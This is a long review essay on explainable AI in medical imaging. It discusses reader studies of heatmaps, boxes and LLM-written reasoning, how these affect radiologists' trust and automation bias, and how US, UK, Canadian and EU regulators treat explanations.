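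On examinations with an abnormality, such as a fracture, accuracy fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after participants saw the heatmap, then rose to 72.4% after they saw the stated diagnosis. (A table in the same paper gives slightly different figures of 62.7%, 58.5% and 70.3%, but shows the same pattern.) The fall was statistically significant, and it was much larger among students (63.3% to 50.7%) than among qualified radiographers (68.4% to 64.5%).

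The heatmaps didn't help participants detect the AI's errors. On examinations that the model got wrong, their accuracy fell from 62.3% to 58.8% after they saw the heatmap and to 57.5% after they saw the AI's diagnosis. Neither fall was statistically significant, but accuracy should have risen if the heatmaps exposed errors. On examinations that the model got right, the heatmaps left accuracy unchanged at 49.2%, and the diagnosis raised it to 62.6%.

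Participants saw the heatmap before they knew what the model had concluded, which may have contributed to the problem. Someone who has found a faint fracture in the wrist and then sees colour over the fingers might doubt the fracture, even if the model had not classified the fingers as abnormal. Heatmaps are also too coarse to trace a thin fracture line, which Rainey and colleagues suggest may explain some of the confusion.

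The rise after the stated diagnosis is harder to interpret because participants had by then seen every image in the examination, and a fracture that is invisible from the front can be obvious from the side. Some of them would have improved without any AI diagnosis. The fall after the heatmap is better evidence because it compares two answers about the same image, given moments apart. However, no group answered twice without seeing a heatmap, and some people change their answer just because they are asked again.

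The viewing conditions were also poor. About 43% of the participants used a mobile phone, and only 3% used a diagnostic workstation. People rely more on the software when a fracture is hard to see on a phone, so radiographers in a hospital might be less easily swayed by it.

### A lung CT study with few errors to reject

Nady, Salem and colleagues (2026) reported a much better result in *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*. Three radiologists assessed 912 CT images twice, first without heatmaps and then with Grad-CAM. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and their reading time fell by about 25%. At those rates, each radiologist would have made about 30 mistakes the first time and about one the second.

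The radiologists had an advantage in the second reading because they had already seen all the images. People who reread scans often notice something they missed and tend to work faster. The paper does not describe any interval between the two readings, or a group that read the images twice without heatmaps. Either would have helped show how much of the gain came from the heatmaps.

The AI model was also too accurate for the study to test whether radiologists can reject wrong advice. Its reported accuracy was 99.5% on a test set of 912 images from 24 patients, although the published counts give 905 out of 912, or 99.2%. It had no false positives and missed seven images with cancer. Automation bias would therefore have led to high scores, since a radiologist who simply copied the model's answers would have been right more than 99% of the time.

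The 912 test images also came from only 24 patients, with 38 images each. Neighbouring slices of the same lung look very similar, so a radiologist who recognises a tumour in one slice has a good chance of recognising it in the next.

The study suggests that heatmaps can help when the model is right and the heatmap is well placed. The highest point of the map was on the marked lesion in 91% of cases, far more often than in most of the chest X-ray studies. A heatmap could show a radiologist where to find a small tumour they had overlooked. This is the usual benefit of a detection aid, and a box around the tumour would probably provide it too.

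### When the software misses the disease

All of this assumes that the screen shows the reader something to question. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), published in *Radiology* in July, examined what happens when it doesn't. The study tested 10 readers from the UK's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers read 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, read them again with Lunit's mammography software. Cameras tracked their eye movements.

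The software had missed the cancer in 14 of these cases. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about 10 cancers recognised to five or six.

By contrast, the readers did better with AI on another 14 cases that had prompts but no cancer. They correctly left 39% of these alone with AI, compared with only 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy woman whose mammogram had three prompts, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did with AI. The low scores may have reassured them, or they may have looked at the areas the AI had marked and seen nothing wrong.

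Readers may have become less willing to mark anything as suspicious in the second round, which could partly explain both why they found fewer cancers and why they raised fewer false alarms. The AI may have caused that change, but every reader did the AI round second, so the study can't separate its effect from that of rereading the same cases. However, the drop in sensitivity was large, and rereading alone would not normally be expected to make experienced readers miss so many more cancers.

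When the software wrongly outlines an area on a mammogram, the reader can compare that area with the surrounding tissue and with the other view, and then dismiss it. A missed cancer has no outline, so the reader has to search the whole mammogram as if the software were not there, and an apparently normal result discourages that effort.

When the software missed a cancer, the readers searched slightly less, fixing their gaze on 0.44 points per second compared with 0.47 without AI. Sensitivity fell by nearly half, so a drop of only about 6% in searching may not be the main explanation. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it.

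The missing mark can also hide useful information. In this study, the software marked only regions that scored at least 10 out of 100. A region that scored 9 looked the same on screen as one that scored 0, although a reader might want to examine the first more closely. A heatmap with the same cut-off would have the same problem.

Showing a heatmap on every mammogram would not easily solve this problem, because the usual colour scaling would put a red area on even a healthy breast. Readers would soon learn to ignore the red areas. Lowering the cut-off would reveal some of the missed cancers but also add false prompts, which take time. In the study, median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no prompts and 34 seconds for those with four or more. The researchers recommend that manufacturers concentrate on reducing misses without increasing the number of prompts.

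### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in too many ways to simply average their results. The table lists the main differences. The first and last studies did not use heatmaps, but they show how readers respond to a wrong suggestion and to a missing mark.

| Study | Readers | Kind of error | Source of the map | Order | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | Planted wrong categories | No map | 10 correct suggestions, then 40 with 12 wrong | Very experienced readers were right 82.3% of the time with correct suggestions and 45.5% with wrong ones |
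| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 hospital clinicians | Predictions from biased models | Heatmaps that marked irrelevant regions | Random assignment to predictions with or without heatmaps | Accuracy fell by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 with them |
| Pesapane and colleagues | 6 breast radiologists | Recommendations shifted by one category | Grad-CAM, possibly from the unaltered model | Alone, then AI, then AI with heatmaps | Automation bias fell from 36.1% to 17.8% |
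| Rainey and colleagues | 94 radiographers and students | Natural errors, on 9 of 21 examinations | The same model that made the errors | Alone, then heatmap, then diagnosis | On abnormal examinations, accuracy went from 65.9% to 57.6% to 72.4% |
| Nady and colleagues | 3 radiologists | Very few errors, none planted | The same model that gave the results | Without heatmaps, then with them | Accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% |
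| Taib and colleagues | 10 breast screening readers | Natural misses | Outlines and scores, with no mark on the missed cancers | Alone, then AI | Sensitivity on missed cancers fell from 71% to 39% |

The order of the readings could explain much of the disagreement between heatmap studies. In the two studies that found large benefits, one in Milan and one on lung CT, clinicians saw the heatmaps last. Jabbour and colleagues assigned heatmaps at random and found a small difference that could have been due to chance. Medical treatments also often look better in before-and-after comparisons than in randomised ones.

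The source of the error could matter just as much. A heatmap from an unaltered model can contradict wrong advice planted by researchers, but it usually can't contradict the model's own mistakes. Rainey and colleagues used real mistakes and found that heatmaps brought no benefit on the examinations the model got wrong. Jabbour's biased models were artificial, but their heatmaps matched the faulty predictions, as they would in a real product with the same fault.

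Expertise might explain why only the Milan readers benefited. They specialised in breast imaging and could judge the tissue under the colour, whereas the hospital clinicians and students had less training in reading images. But expertise can't be the whole explanation, because within the Milan study bias fell most among the least experienced radiologists.

Jabbour's study is the strongest evidence on whether heatmaps protect clinicians in general, because of its size and random assignment. Whether they protect specialist radiologists is still unknown. A convincing test would randomly assign a few dozen radiologists to see the same wrong results with or without heatmaps. The errors would have to be ones a product actually made, including missed findings, and the heatmaps would have to come from the same model. The test would also need enough correct results to show whether heatmaps lead radiologists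 to reject good advice.

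## How does the form of an explanation change clinicians' trust?

The form of an explanation affects how quickly and how often clinicians follow AI advice. There is much less evidence that any form helps them tell right advice from wrong. Trials that compare heatmaps with no heatmap don't show whether another form would work better, such as a box drawn on the image, a similar case, or reasoning written out by a language model.

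### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) separates trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. A radiologist may say that she distrusts a product and still follow most of its advice. Researchers usually measure stated trust with a questionnaire, and reliance by counting how often people follow the advice. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice.

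Stated trust and reliance can both rise while appropriate reliance falls. Suppose a radiologist reads ten films with software that is right on seven of them and wrong on three, and the vendor then adds a persuasive explanation:

| | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust, out of 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Right advice followed | 6 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Wrong advice followed | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
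| Reliance (all advice followed) | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Appropriate reliance (right advice followed or wrong advice rejected) | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The radiologist now likes the software better and always follows it, but handles one film fewer correctly.

A single figure for appropriate reliance can also mislead. If software is right on nine films out of ten, a clinician who always follows it scores nine out of ten, so it is safer to measure reliance on right and wrong advice separately. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that may be due to chance. The explanations made participants somewhat more willing to follow the software, and this effect did not differ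 measurably between right and wrong advice.

Observing what clinicians do is a better way to measure their trust than giving them questionnaires. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes clinicians who report scepticism about AI advice but rely on it in practice. Most research on appropriate reliance comes from other fields. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which tested novices, so the few with physicians deserve a closer look.

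### A box or a typical case

Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues ran one of the largest such experiments, with 220 US physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. The Radiological Society of North America published the experiment in its journal and summarised it in *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024).

Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from a supposed AI assistant called ChestAId. Radiologists had prepared the advice beforehand, and each physician received correct advice on six X-rays and incorrect advice on two. The researchers randomly assigned each physician one of two kinds of explanation. One was a box around the region that had supposedly led to the advice. The other showed the patient's X-ray beside a typical example of the suggested diagnosis, with a note that the software had found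 the two similar.

| Advice | Correct diagnoses with a box | Correct diagnoses with a typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% (541 of 583) | 85.3% (617 of 723) |
| Wrong | 23.6% (45 of 191) | 26.1% (62 of 238) |

When the advice was right, physicians were clearly more accurate with the box than with the typical case. The largest gains were on a film with a rib fracture (64% accuracy with the box, 46% with the typical case) and on one with a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest (97% and 80%). This makes sense, because a box shows the physician where to look for a faint fracture line, unlike a picture of another patient's fracture.

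When the advice was wrong, the difference was not statistically significant. Each physician saw only two wrong suggestions, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Accuracy was very low with either explanation, but no physician received advice without one, so the results do not show whether either explanation was better or worse than advice alone.

The researchers also measured "simple trust", which they define as reliance without verification, from how closely a physician's diagnosis agreed with the advice and how long the physician spent considering it. A simplified version of the measure divides agreement by time. If full agreement counts as 100, accepting the advice after 10 seconds scores 10, and accepting it after 40 seconds scores 2.5. Rejecting the advice gives a negative score, and faster rejections score lower.

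Physicians scored higher on this measure with boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. They spent about 19 seconds on advice with a box and about 23 seconds on advice with a typical case. The researchers see a risk of over-reliance, and they may be right, but speed alone does not show that physicians skipped the check. A physician can inspect one marked spot faster than two whole X-rays, so some of the quick agreement may have come from quicker checking.

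The physicians did not seem to notice the effect. Their ratings of the advice's usefulness and their confidence in their own diagnoses did not differ significantly between the two explanations. A vendor that only surveyed its users would have concluded that the type of explanation made little difference.

Three radiologists drew the boxes to imitate a good AI system, making them tighter when the displayed confidence was high. The experiment therefore tests the effect of pointing to a location, much as a detection aid such as ChestView does, rather than the effect of a heatmap. Computed heatmaps are usually less precise than these boxes, so they might not speed up physicians or help them as much.

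An explanation that shows examples can persuade people more than one that shows which features mattered to the AI. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who had the wrong answer were more likely to switch to the AI's right one if they saw examples than if they saw features. But when the AI was wrong, people who saw examples were worse at keeping their own right answer than people who saw no explanation.

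### Written text against heatmaps

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared computed heatmaps with written explanations. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students, mostly from the UK and Romania, who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each assessed 80 films, 20 with each of four displays, which came in random order: the AI's advice alone, with a Grad-CAM heatmap, with a written explanation, and with both. Participants believed they were using four different AI models, but the same image classifier produced all the advice, and it was right on 70% of the films.

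The written explanations came from a language component trained on sentences from real radiology reports. The system chose a finding, such as pneumonia, and then generated a sentence to go with it. Such a sentence tends to support the finding even when the finding is wrong.

Three radiologists judged whether the advice was right, and separately scored how much correct information each explanation contained. The two can differ. For example, the software might correctly describe a hazy area at the base of the lung but wrongly call it pneumonia. Kayser and colleagues split the explanations into a more correct half and a less correct half, which gave four combinations:

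| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| More correct explanation | Convincing | Misleading |
| Less correct explanation | Confusing | Revealing |

Over all the films together, the display made no significant difference to accuracy, because gains in some combinations cancelled out losses in others.

When the AI's advice was wrong, participants' accuracy was 6.2 percentage points lower with text alone than with a heatmap alone, and 7.3 points lower than with both. Wrong advice paired with fairly correct text misled participants most. They were then 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than if they had seen no explanation.

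The same readiness to agree helped when the AI's advice was right but its explanation was poor. In these cases, participants were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with a heatmap, because poor text led them to reject correct advice less often than a poor heatmap did. Overall, they agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text and an average of 63.8% with the other displays.

Participants took more account of the quality of a heatmap, which could help or harm them. When the heatmap's quality matched that of the advice (the convincing and revealing combinations), a heatmap with text raised accuracy by 6.3 points compared with no explanation, though another passage of the paper gives 4.3 points. When the two did not match, a heatmap alone lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. The gain from combining text and heatmap in matching cases remained significant after correction for the number of tests,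 but some of the paper's other results did not.

Doctors cannot choose to see only matching explanations, so the benefit in practice depends on how common those explanations are. The researchers picked films to cover the full range of explanation scores, so the mix in a hospital could be better or worse. The false flags that Chapagai and colleagues studied usually came with heatmaps centred on the chest, which suggests that misleading explanations may not be rare.

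Participants' stated preferences poorly predicted which display helped them. They ranked the text display highest on average and the heatmap display lowest, slightly below no explanation. They also guessed that the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text. Stated trust was therefore highest for the text display, which led to the most over-reliance.

### Step-by-step reasoning from a language model

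Longer written reasoning might give a radiologist more to check. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, April 2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists, who had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and typed the diagnosis instead of choosing from options.

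The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. One group saw a single diagnosis with little or no reasoning. Another saw a list of five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification. A third saw one diagnosis with the reasoning written out step by step. The researchers left the model's mistakes in the output.

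| Output | Cases the model got right | Change in radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 15 of 20 | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| List of five | 13 of 20 (first answer) | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step by step | 16 of 20 | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation that came with the wrong answer was correct. For the list, the figures show how often radiologists gave the model's first answer.

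The list did badly, even though doctors are trained to consider several diagnoses and a list seems to encourage that. The right diagnosis was second in three of the seven cases where the first was wrong, but radiologists still followed the wrong first answer most of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking of others.

They conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists find and correct the model's errors. Their figures show this advantage over the list but not over the short answer, because radiologists in the step-by-step and short-answer groups both followed roughly three in ten wrong answers. The step-by-step group did follow right answers more often than the short-answer group when the explanation contained errors (94.0% against 81.2%), but the two groups were almost equal when the explanation was correct.

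Part of the gain also came from better answers, because GPT-4 was right more often when asked to reason step by step. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong, radiologists' accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the short answer. Step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage in these cases. However, this check excluded the cases in which the outputs differed most, and another analysis that adjusted for the correctness of the answers still favoured step-by-step reasoning. Each group had only 23 to 30 radiologists, so some of the difference may also be due to chance differences between the groups.

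Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning, like a heatmap, can be plausible without being faithful. A radiologist can usefully check the stated steps against the scan and medical knowledge, but this doesn't show whether the model used those steps to reach its answer. The GPT-4 version in the experiment dates from early 2024. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but it is unknown how easily radiologists would notice the remaining ones.

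As in the ChestAId experiment, opinions did not reveal the differences. Radiologists rated the three outputs about equally helpful.

### What clinicians say about heatmaps

*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, and 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. The physicians rated a box with a written report above the other formats. But half of them trusted false diagnoses across the formats tested.

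Heatmaps can also make clinicians distrust an accurate model. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier for distal myopathy, a group of inherited muscle diseases. The classifier was right on about 95% of the 1,371 MRI images it was tested on. Seven radiologists, mostly residents and clinical researchers, then looked at five of its heatmaps. Five said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two tended to distrust it.

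The seven clinicians complained mainly that the colour on the heatmaps covered too much. One called the maps "very broad and generic", and others pointed to colour outside the muscles or on only one side of the body. None of the seven agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant areas.

A deletion test suggests that the clinicians were right to distrust the heatmaps. On average, blurring the most strongly coloured parts of an image first changed the model's output barely more than blurring the least coloured parts first, so the maps seem to have contained little information about what the model used. The model's diagnoses could still have been correct, and if a radiologist rejected correct diagnoses because of the maps, the maps would have caused under-reliance.

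It is uncertain whether that would have happened, because the study measured only stated trust, and the radiologists did not use the model to make diagnoses. The paper is also unclear about whether its trust question was meant to cover the whole model or only its explanations. With only seven people and five maps, the result is best read as a warning that a poor explanation can reduce trust in a good classifier.

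### Why residents changed their readings

Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, asked clinicians why they made individual decisions. Ten radiology residents in Romania, with 3 to 12 months of experience in breast imaging, read 112 mammography examinations without AI. Four weeks later they reread them with BreastView, a Gleamer product that marks suspicious regions and rates the suspicion as low, medium or high. They could also see their earlier assessments. The study counted each breast separately, which gave 2,230 pairs of readings.

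The residents changed the BI-RADS category in 216 readings and changed only their confidence in another 325. Each time, they chose a reason from three options:

| Reason | Category changed (216 readings) | Only confidence changed (325 readings) |
|---|---|---|
| AI highlighted an overlooked finding | 79 (36.6%) | 18 (5.5%) |
| Trust in AI over their own first judgement | 70 (32.4%) | 271 (83.4%) |
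| Other or unclear | 67 (31.0%) | 36 (11.1%) |

An overlooked finding is a good reason to change a category, because the resident can look at the marked spot and judge it. Trust in the AI is a weaker reason, because it does not require another look at the image. Yet residents cited trust for about a third of the category changes and most of the confidence changes. The wording of that answer option may exaggerate how much they relied on trust. A resident who kept the same category had not put the AI's judgement above their own, and may have picked the option to say that the AI agreed with them.

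Confidence rose much more than agreement with experts. The share of readings with a confidence of 4 or 5 out of 5 rose from 70.0% to 81.3%. The share that exactly matched the category chosen by two expert radiologists rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%, an increase that may be due to chance. Of the 216 category changes, 131 moved closer to the experts' category and 80 further away.

The residents did improve on the most important decision. The experts put some breasts in category 4 or 5, which usually leads to a biopsy. Residents put 72.0% of those breasts in category 4 or 5 without AI and 82.3% with it, and their false alarms did not increase. Exact agreement on the category may therefore understate the benefit.

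Like several of the earlier reader studies, this one had no group that reread the images without AI, so some of the residents' extra confidence may have come from seeing the same mammogram and their own answer again. BreastView's marks also come with a suspicion rating, so the study cannot separate the effect of marking a location from the effect of the rating.

### From a web page to a reading room

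Across these experiments, changing the form of an explanation mostly changed how readily clinicians agreed with the AI. Text increased agreement in Kayser's experiment, and boxes led clinicians to agree faster in the ChestAId experiment. The best evidence that explanations improved clinicians' judgement is for text combined with a heatmap, and it applies only when the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice.

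The three experiments that directly compared forms of explanation all took place online, with short case descriptions and no real patients. Every group worked under the same artificial conditions, so comparisons between forms should carry over to hospitals better than the exact rates at which participants followed wrong advice. If a list of five diagnoses draws radiologists towards a wrong first answer online, it could well do the same at work.

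One reason is the error rate. The advice was wrong on a quarter of the films in the ChestAId experiment and on 30% in Kayser's. Radiologists who use a product every day learn how often it is wrong, and adjust. If it is rarely wrong, they may stop checking it. If most of its flags are false, as can happen when a disease is rare, they may ignore them, whatever explanation comes with them. None of these experiments followed clinicians for long enough to see either change.

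Explanations also take time to read. Kayser's participants spent 36 seconds on a film without an explanation and 43 seconds on one with text and a heatmap. The extra seven seconds matter little in an experiment, but they add up to almost 12 minutes over 100 films. A radiologist with a full worklist might glance at the heatmap and skip the text, and so lose the benefit of combining them. But a radiologist at work is also responsible for the patient and can compare the film with earlier ones or ask a colleague, which should make wrong advice easier to reject.

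A hospital could test how the form of an explanation affects radiologists' trust by randomly varying the form from case to case in a product it already uses and recording what the radiologists decide. It would also need to wait for follow-up scans or biopsies to learn which advice was right. Otherwise, it would learn only which form made radiologists agree with the AI more often.

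## Should approval depend on explanations?

Regulators in the US, the UK, Canada and the European Union mostly ask manufacturers for information about a device as a whole, and rarely for an explanation of each result. The experiments so far support that choice. Approval should depend mainly on how accurate a device is and how clinicians use it, including at hospitals that supplied none of the training data. Regulators should not require a heatmap for approval, but they should require a manufacturer that presents one as an explanation to test it.

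People in this debate use "explanation" for two different things. A hospital buying a pneumothorax detector may want to know which films the developer trained it on and how often it is wrong, and a manual can provide that information. A radiologist looking at a flagged film wants to know why the software flagged that patient, which requires an explanation computed for each film.

### What the US rules ask for

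The US rule that comes closest to requiring explanations determines which software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software for clinicians, but not software that analyses medical images. To qualify, software must also work from medical information such as symptoms and test results, offer recommendations instead of directives, and let the clinician "independently review the basis" of those recommendations so that the clinician does not rely mainly on them.

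Software must meet all these criteria to be exempt, so imaging AI stays under FDA control however good its explanations are. The current guidance on the exemption, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is final but not binding. According to an FDA presentation, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a suggested diagnosis, provided it meets certain other conditions. If the same software also analyses the image to produce those findings, the rules apply in full. The American College of Radiology (ACR) sees this as confirming the FDA's earlier position.

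Even for software that can qualify, "the basis" is mostly information about the product. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies, according to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). The agency also recommends telling the clinician about gaps in the patient's data, such as a missing test result, and considers it helpful to show how the software applied its logic to that patient. For example, the software might list which criteria in a treatment guideline the patient meets. Unlike a heatmap, such a list gives the clinician specific criteria to check against the medical record.

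The FDA does not accept that clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation when a decision is urgent, because they are unlikely to have enough time. That reasoning would count against relying on heatmaps in an emergency department, even if imaging software could qualify for the exemption. When a patient has a collapsing lung, for example, a wrong result matters most and the doctor has the least time to question it.

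US, Canadian and British regulators agreed on a broader set of recommendations in June 2024. In the FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, they define transparency as communicating a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available, logic", meaning how the device reached a result. The regulators consider the logic valuable to provide when it is available and easy to understand, but they present the principles as considerations, so a manufacturer may leave it out. Most of the recommended information concerns the device: known biases, ways it can fail, groups of patients missing from the test data, and how a hospital can test it locally.

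The most detailed document, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is draft guidance published in January 2025 and not yet final. Under the draft, a manufacturer would describe each model in enough detail for a competent specialist to build an equivalent one, including its inputs, its design and how the developer chose its thresholds. That description goes to the FDA's reviewers and would be of little use to a radiologist reading a scan. The draft also recommends evidence that users correctly understand and apply the information they receive. This could matter for heatmaps, because a radiologist could mistake an attribution map for an outline of the disease.

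In the same draft, the FDA notes that users have difficulty seeing how models work and that models can learn features unrelated to the disease. Its main answer is more testing, with separate results for different patient groups and data from several sites. It suggests that three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate.

Finalising the draft was a second-tier priority for the FDA in fiscal 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported on 2 October that it had become a top priority for fiscal 2027. Even the final version would only make recommendations, so it could not oblige anyone to provide a heatmap.

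### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU's binding AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess. This covers most diagnostic imaging software. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, limitations and known risks. They must also cover its ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable".

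Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly and override it. The article mentions interpretation tools as something to take into account but doesn't require a particular one. A manufacturer could try to comply by providing a heatmap, a lesion outline or a well-tested confidence score.

Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions that affect them. The right applies to uses on a separate list, which includes credit scoring and emergency patient triage but not diagnostic imaging as such.

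As adopted in 2024, the Act was due to apply Articles 13 and 14 to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest.

| Text | Legal force | Information about the device | Explanation of a single result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA decision-support guidance, 2026 | Final, not binding | Purpose, inputs, data and validation results | Patient-specific information, for software that does not analyse images |
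| US, Canadian and UK principles, 2024 | Voluntary | Performance, biases, known failures and monitoring | The model's logic, when available and easily understood |
| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices, 2025 | Draft as of October 2026, not binding | Model design, data, subgroup results and usability | Nothing binding |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Binding once they apply | Accuracy, limitations, risks and oversight measures | Relevant information "where applicable" |

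None of these texts requires a heatmap. Requiring one in all imaging software would also conflict with the US rule that triage software may not point the user to a location in the image.

### The argument for relying on validation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that current explanations cannot assure a clinician that an individual decision is right. A heatmap shows where the model found its evidence but not what the evidence was, and clinicians tend to assume it was something sensible. They would rely instead on thorough validation, inside and outside the hospital that supplied the data, and they caution against requiring explanations. They still consider explanations useful for studying a model's overall behavior.

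The later evidence mostly supports them. In the three-hospital study, the location of the heatmap's colour was nearly useless for spotting false alarms at two of the sites, and heatmaps made no significant difference when 457 clinicians received advice from biased models.

The argument shows that heatmaps are a poor substitute for validation, but validation doesn't establish that an individual decision is correct either. If a device detects 97% of pneumothoraces, the radiologist still doesn't know whether the film on the screen shows one of the 3% it misses. To judge that, they need a second reading, a further test or a confidence score that works at their hospital.

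Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, object to explanations that come from a second, simpler model built to imitate the one that made the decision. The user understands the simpler model and mistakes this for understanding the original. The objection fits LIME, but it fits a class activation map less well, because that map is an exact breakdown of the score. A doctor can still read a reason into an exact map and wrongly believe they understand the decision.

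### Medicines that nobody can explain

*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) argues that it would be odd to demand a better understanding of software than of drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled account of why it works. They have good reason to, because studies showed that patients improved. Theories about causes have often been wrong, so a good trial is a stronger reason to trust a treatment than a plausible mechanism.

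This is a good argument against making explanations compulsory, but anyone who accepts it must also accept a high standard of evidence. Trials of lithium measured patient outcomes, whereas many imaging devices reached the US market on a test of accuracy, sometimes with a reader study. ContaCT reached it with a test on 300 scans. The Swedish screening trial of more than 105,000 women is closer to what London's comparison requires, but few imaging products have comparable evidence.

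Software also changes more than a pill does. A lithium tablet is chemically the same in every hospital, though patients respond differently. An image classifier receives different input when a hospital buys a new scanner, and the manufacturer can change the classifier with an update. A trial of the old version is then weaker evidence about the new one. This weakens the comparison with drugs, but the remedy is to repeat the tests, because a heatmap would not show whether the new version was still accurate.

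### Models that are interpretable by design

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, Rudin (2019) agrees that after-the-fact explanations are unreliable, but concludes that developers should build models whose reasoning people can follow directly. She argues that an explanation that matched a complicated model perfectly would be as complicated as the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. She also notes that heatmaps for a correct label and an absurd one can look almost the same. She suggests that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well.

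Part of ContaCT works this way, but the triage rule keeps its artery measurement off the specialist's screen. If specialists could see the measurement, they could look at the scan and notice when the software had lost track of the artery halfway along. That would be a much more useful check on the result than a red patch over one side of the brain.

Many findings on a chest X-ray, though, have no agreed measurement that a model could use. A pixel's brightness means little alone, so the model has to learn its own features, and someone then has to work out what they represent. Attri-Net showed that people can do this with planted text, which is easier to recognise than a subtle texture. Rudin's proposed rule also depends on someone having built an interpretable model for comparison. A manufacturer that never tried to build one could truthfully report that none existed. Regulators could instead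 ask manufacturers whether they tried a simpler design and how it performed, which would take little effort.

An interpretable model would still need validation. A radiologist may be able to follow every step of a rule that uses the wrong threshold for the hospital's patients.

### What validation leaves out

The best reply to these critics is that validation reveals only the faults it is designed to measure. A classifier that relied on the "PORTABLE" label, for example, might pass a test at every hospital. Researchers would report accuracy separately for portable films only if they already suspected the label, and in Zech's work a heatmap raised that suspicion.

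This is a strong reason for developers to make heatmaps, and perhaps for regulators to ask what a developer found in them, but a weaker reason to show them to clinicians. Once a developer suspects the label, the accuracy figures for each type of film provide the evidence, and regulators can use those figures whether or not the final product displays a heatmap. Heatmaps can also mislead developers during this search by highlighting a marker that the model learned nothing from or missing a cue spread over the whole image.

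Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2022), in *Machine learning in medicine*, argue more broadly against relying on validation alone. In their view, medical negligence law assumes a human who can give reasons, so recommendations from opaque software leave it unclear who should be held responsible for a mistake. They also expect biases to be easier to find in models that people can explain, and consider interpretability important for winning the trust of patients and doctors.

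If a radiologist follows wrong advice from the software and a cancer goes untreated, a court may ask whether following it was reasonable. A record of the heatmap the radiologist saw would help answer that. But an unfaithful heatmap could mislead the court just as it misled the radiologist, and a vivid one could make a sensible decision to ignore the software look careless afterwards. The manufacturer's validation results and any warnings about similar patients would be better evidence of what the radiologist should have known.

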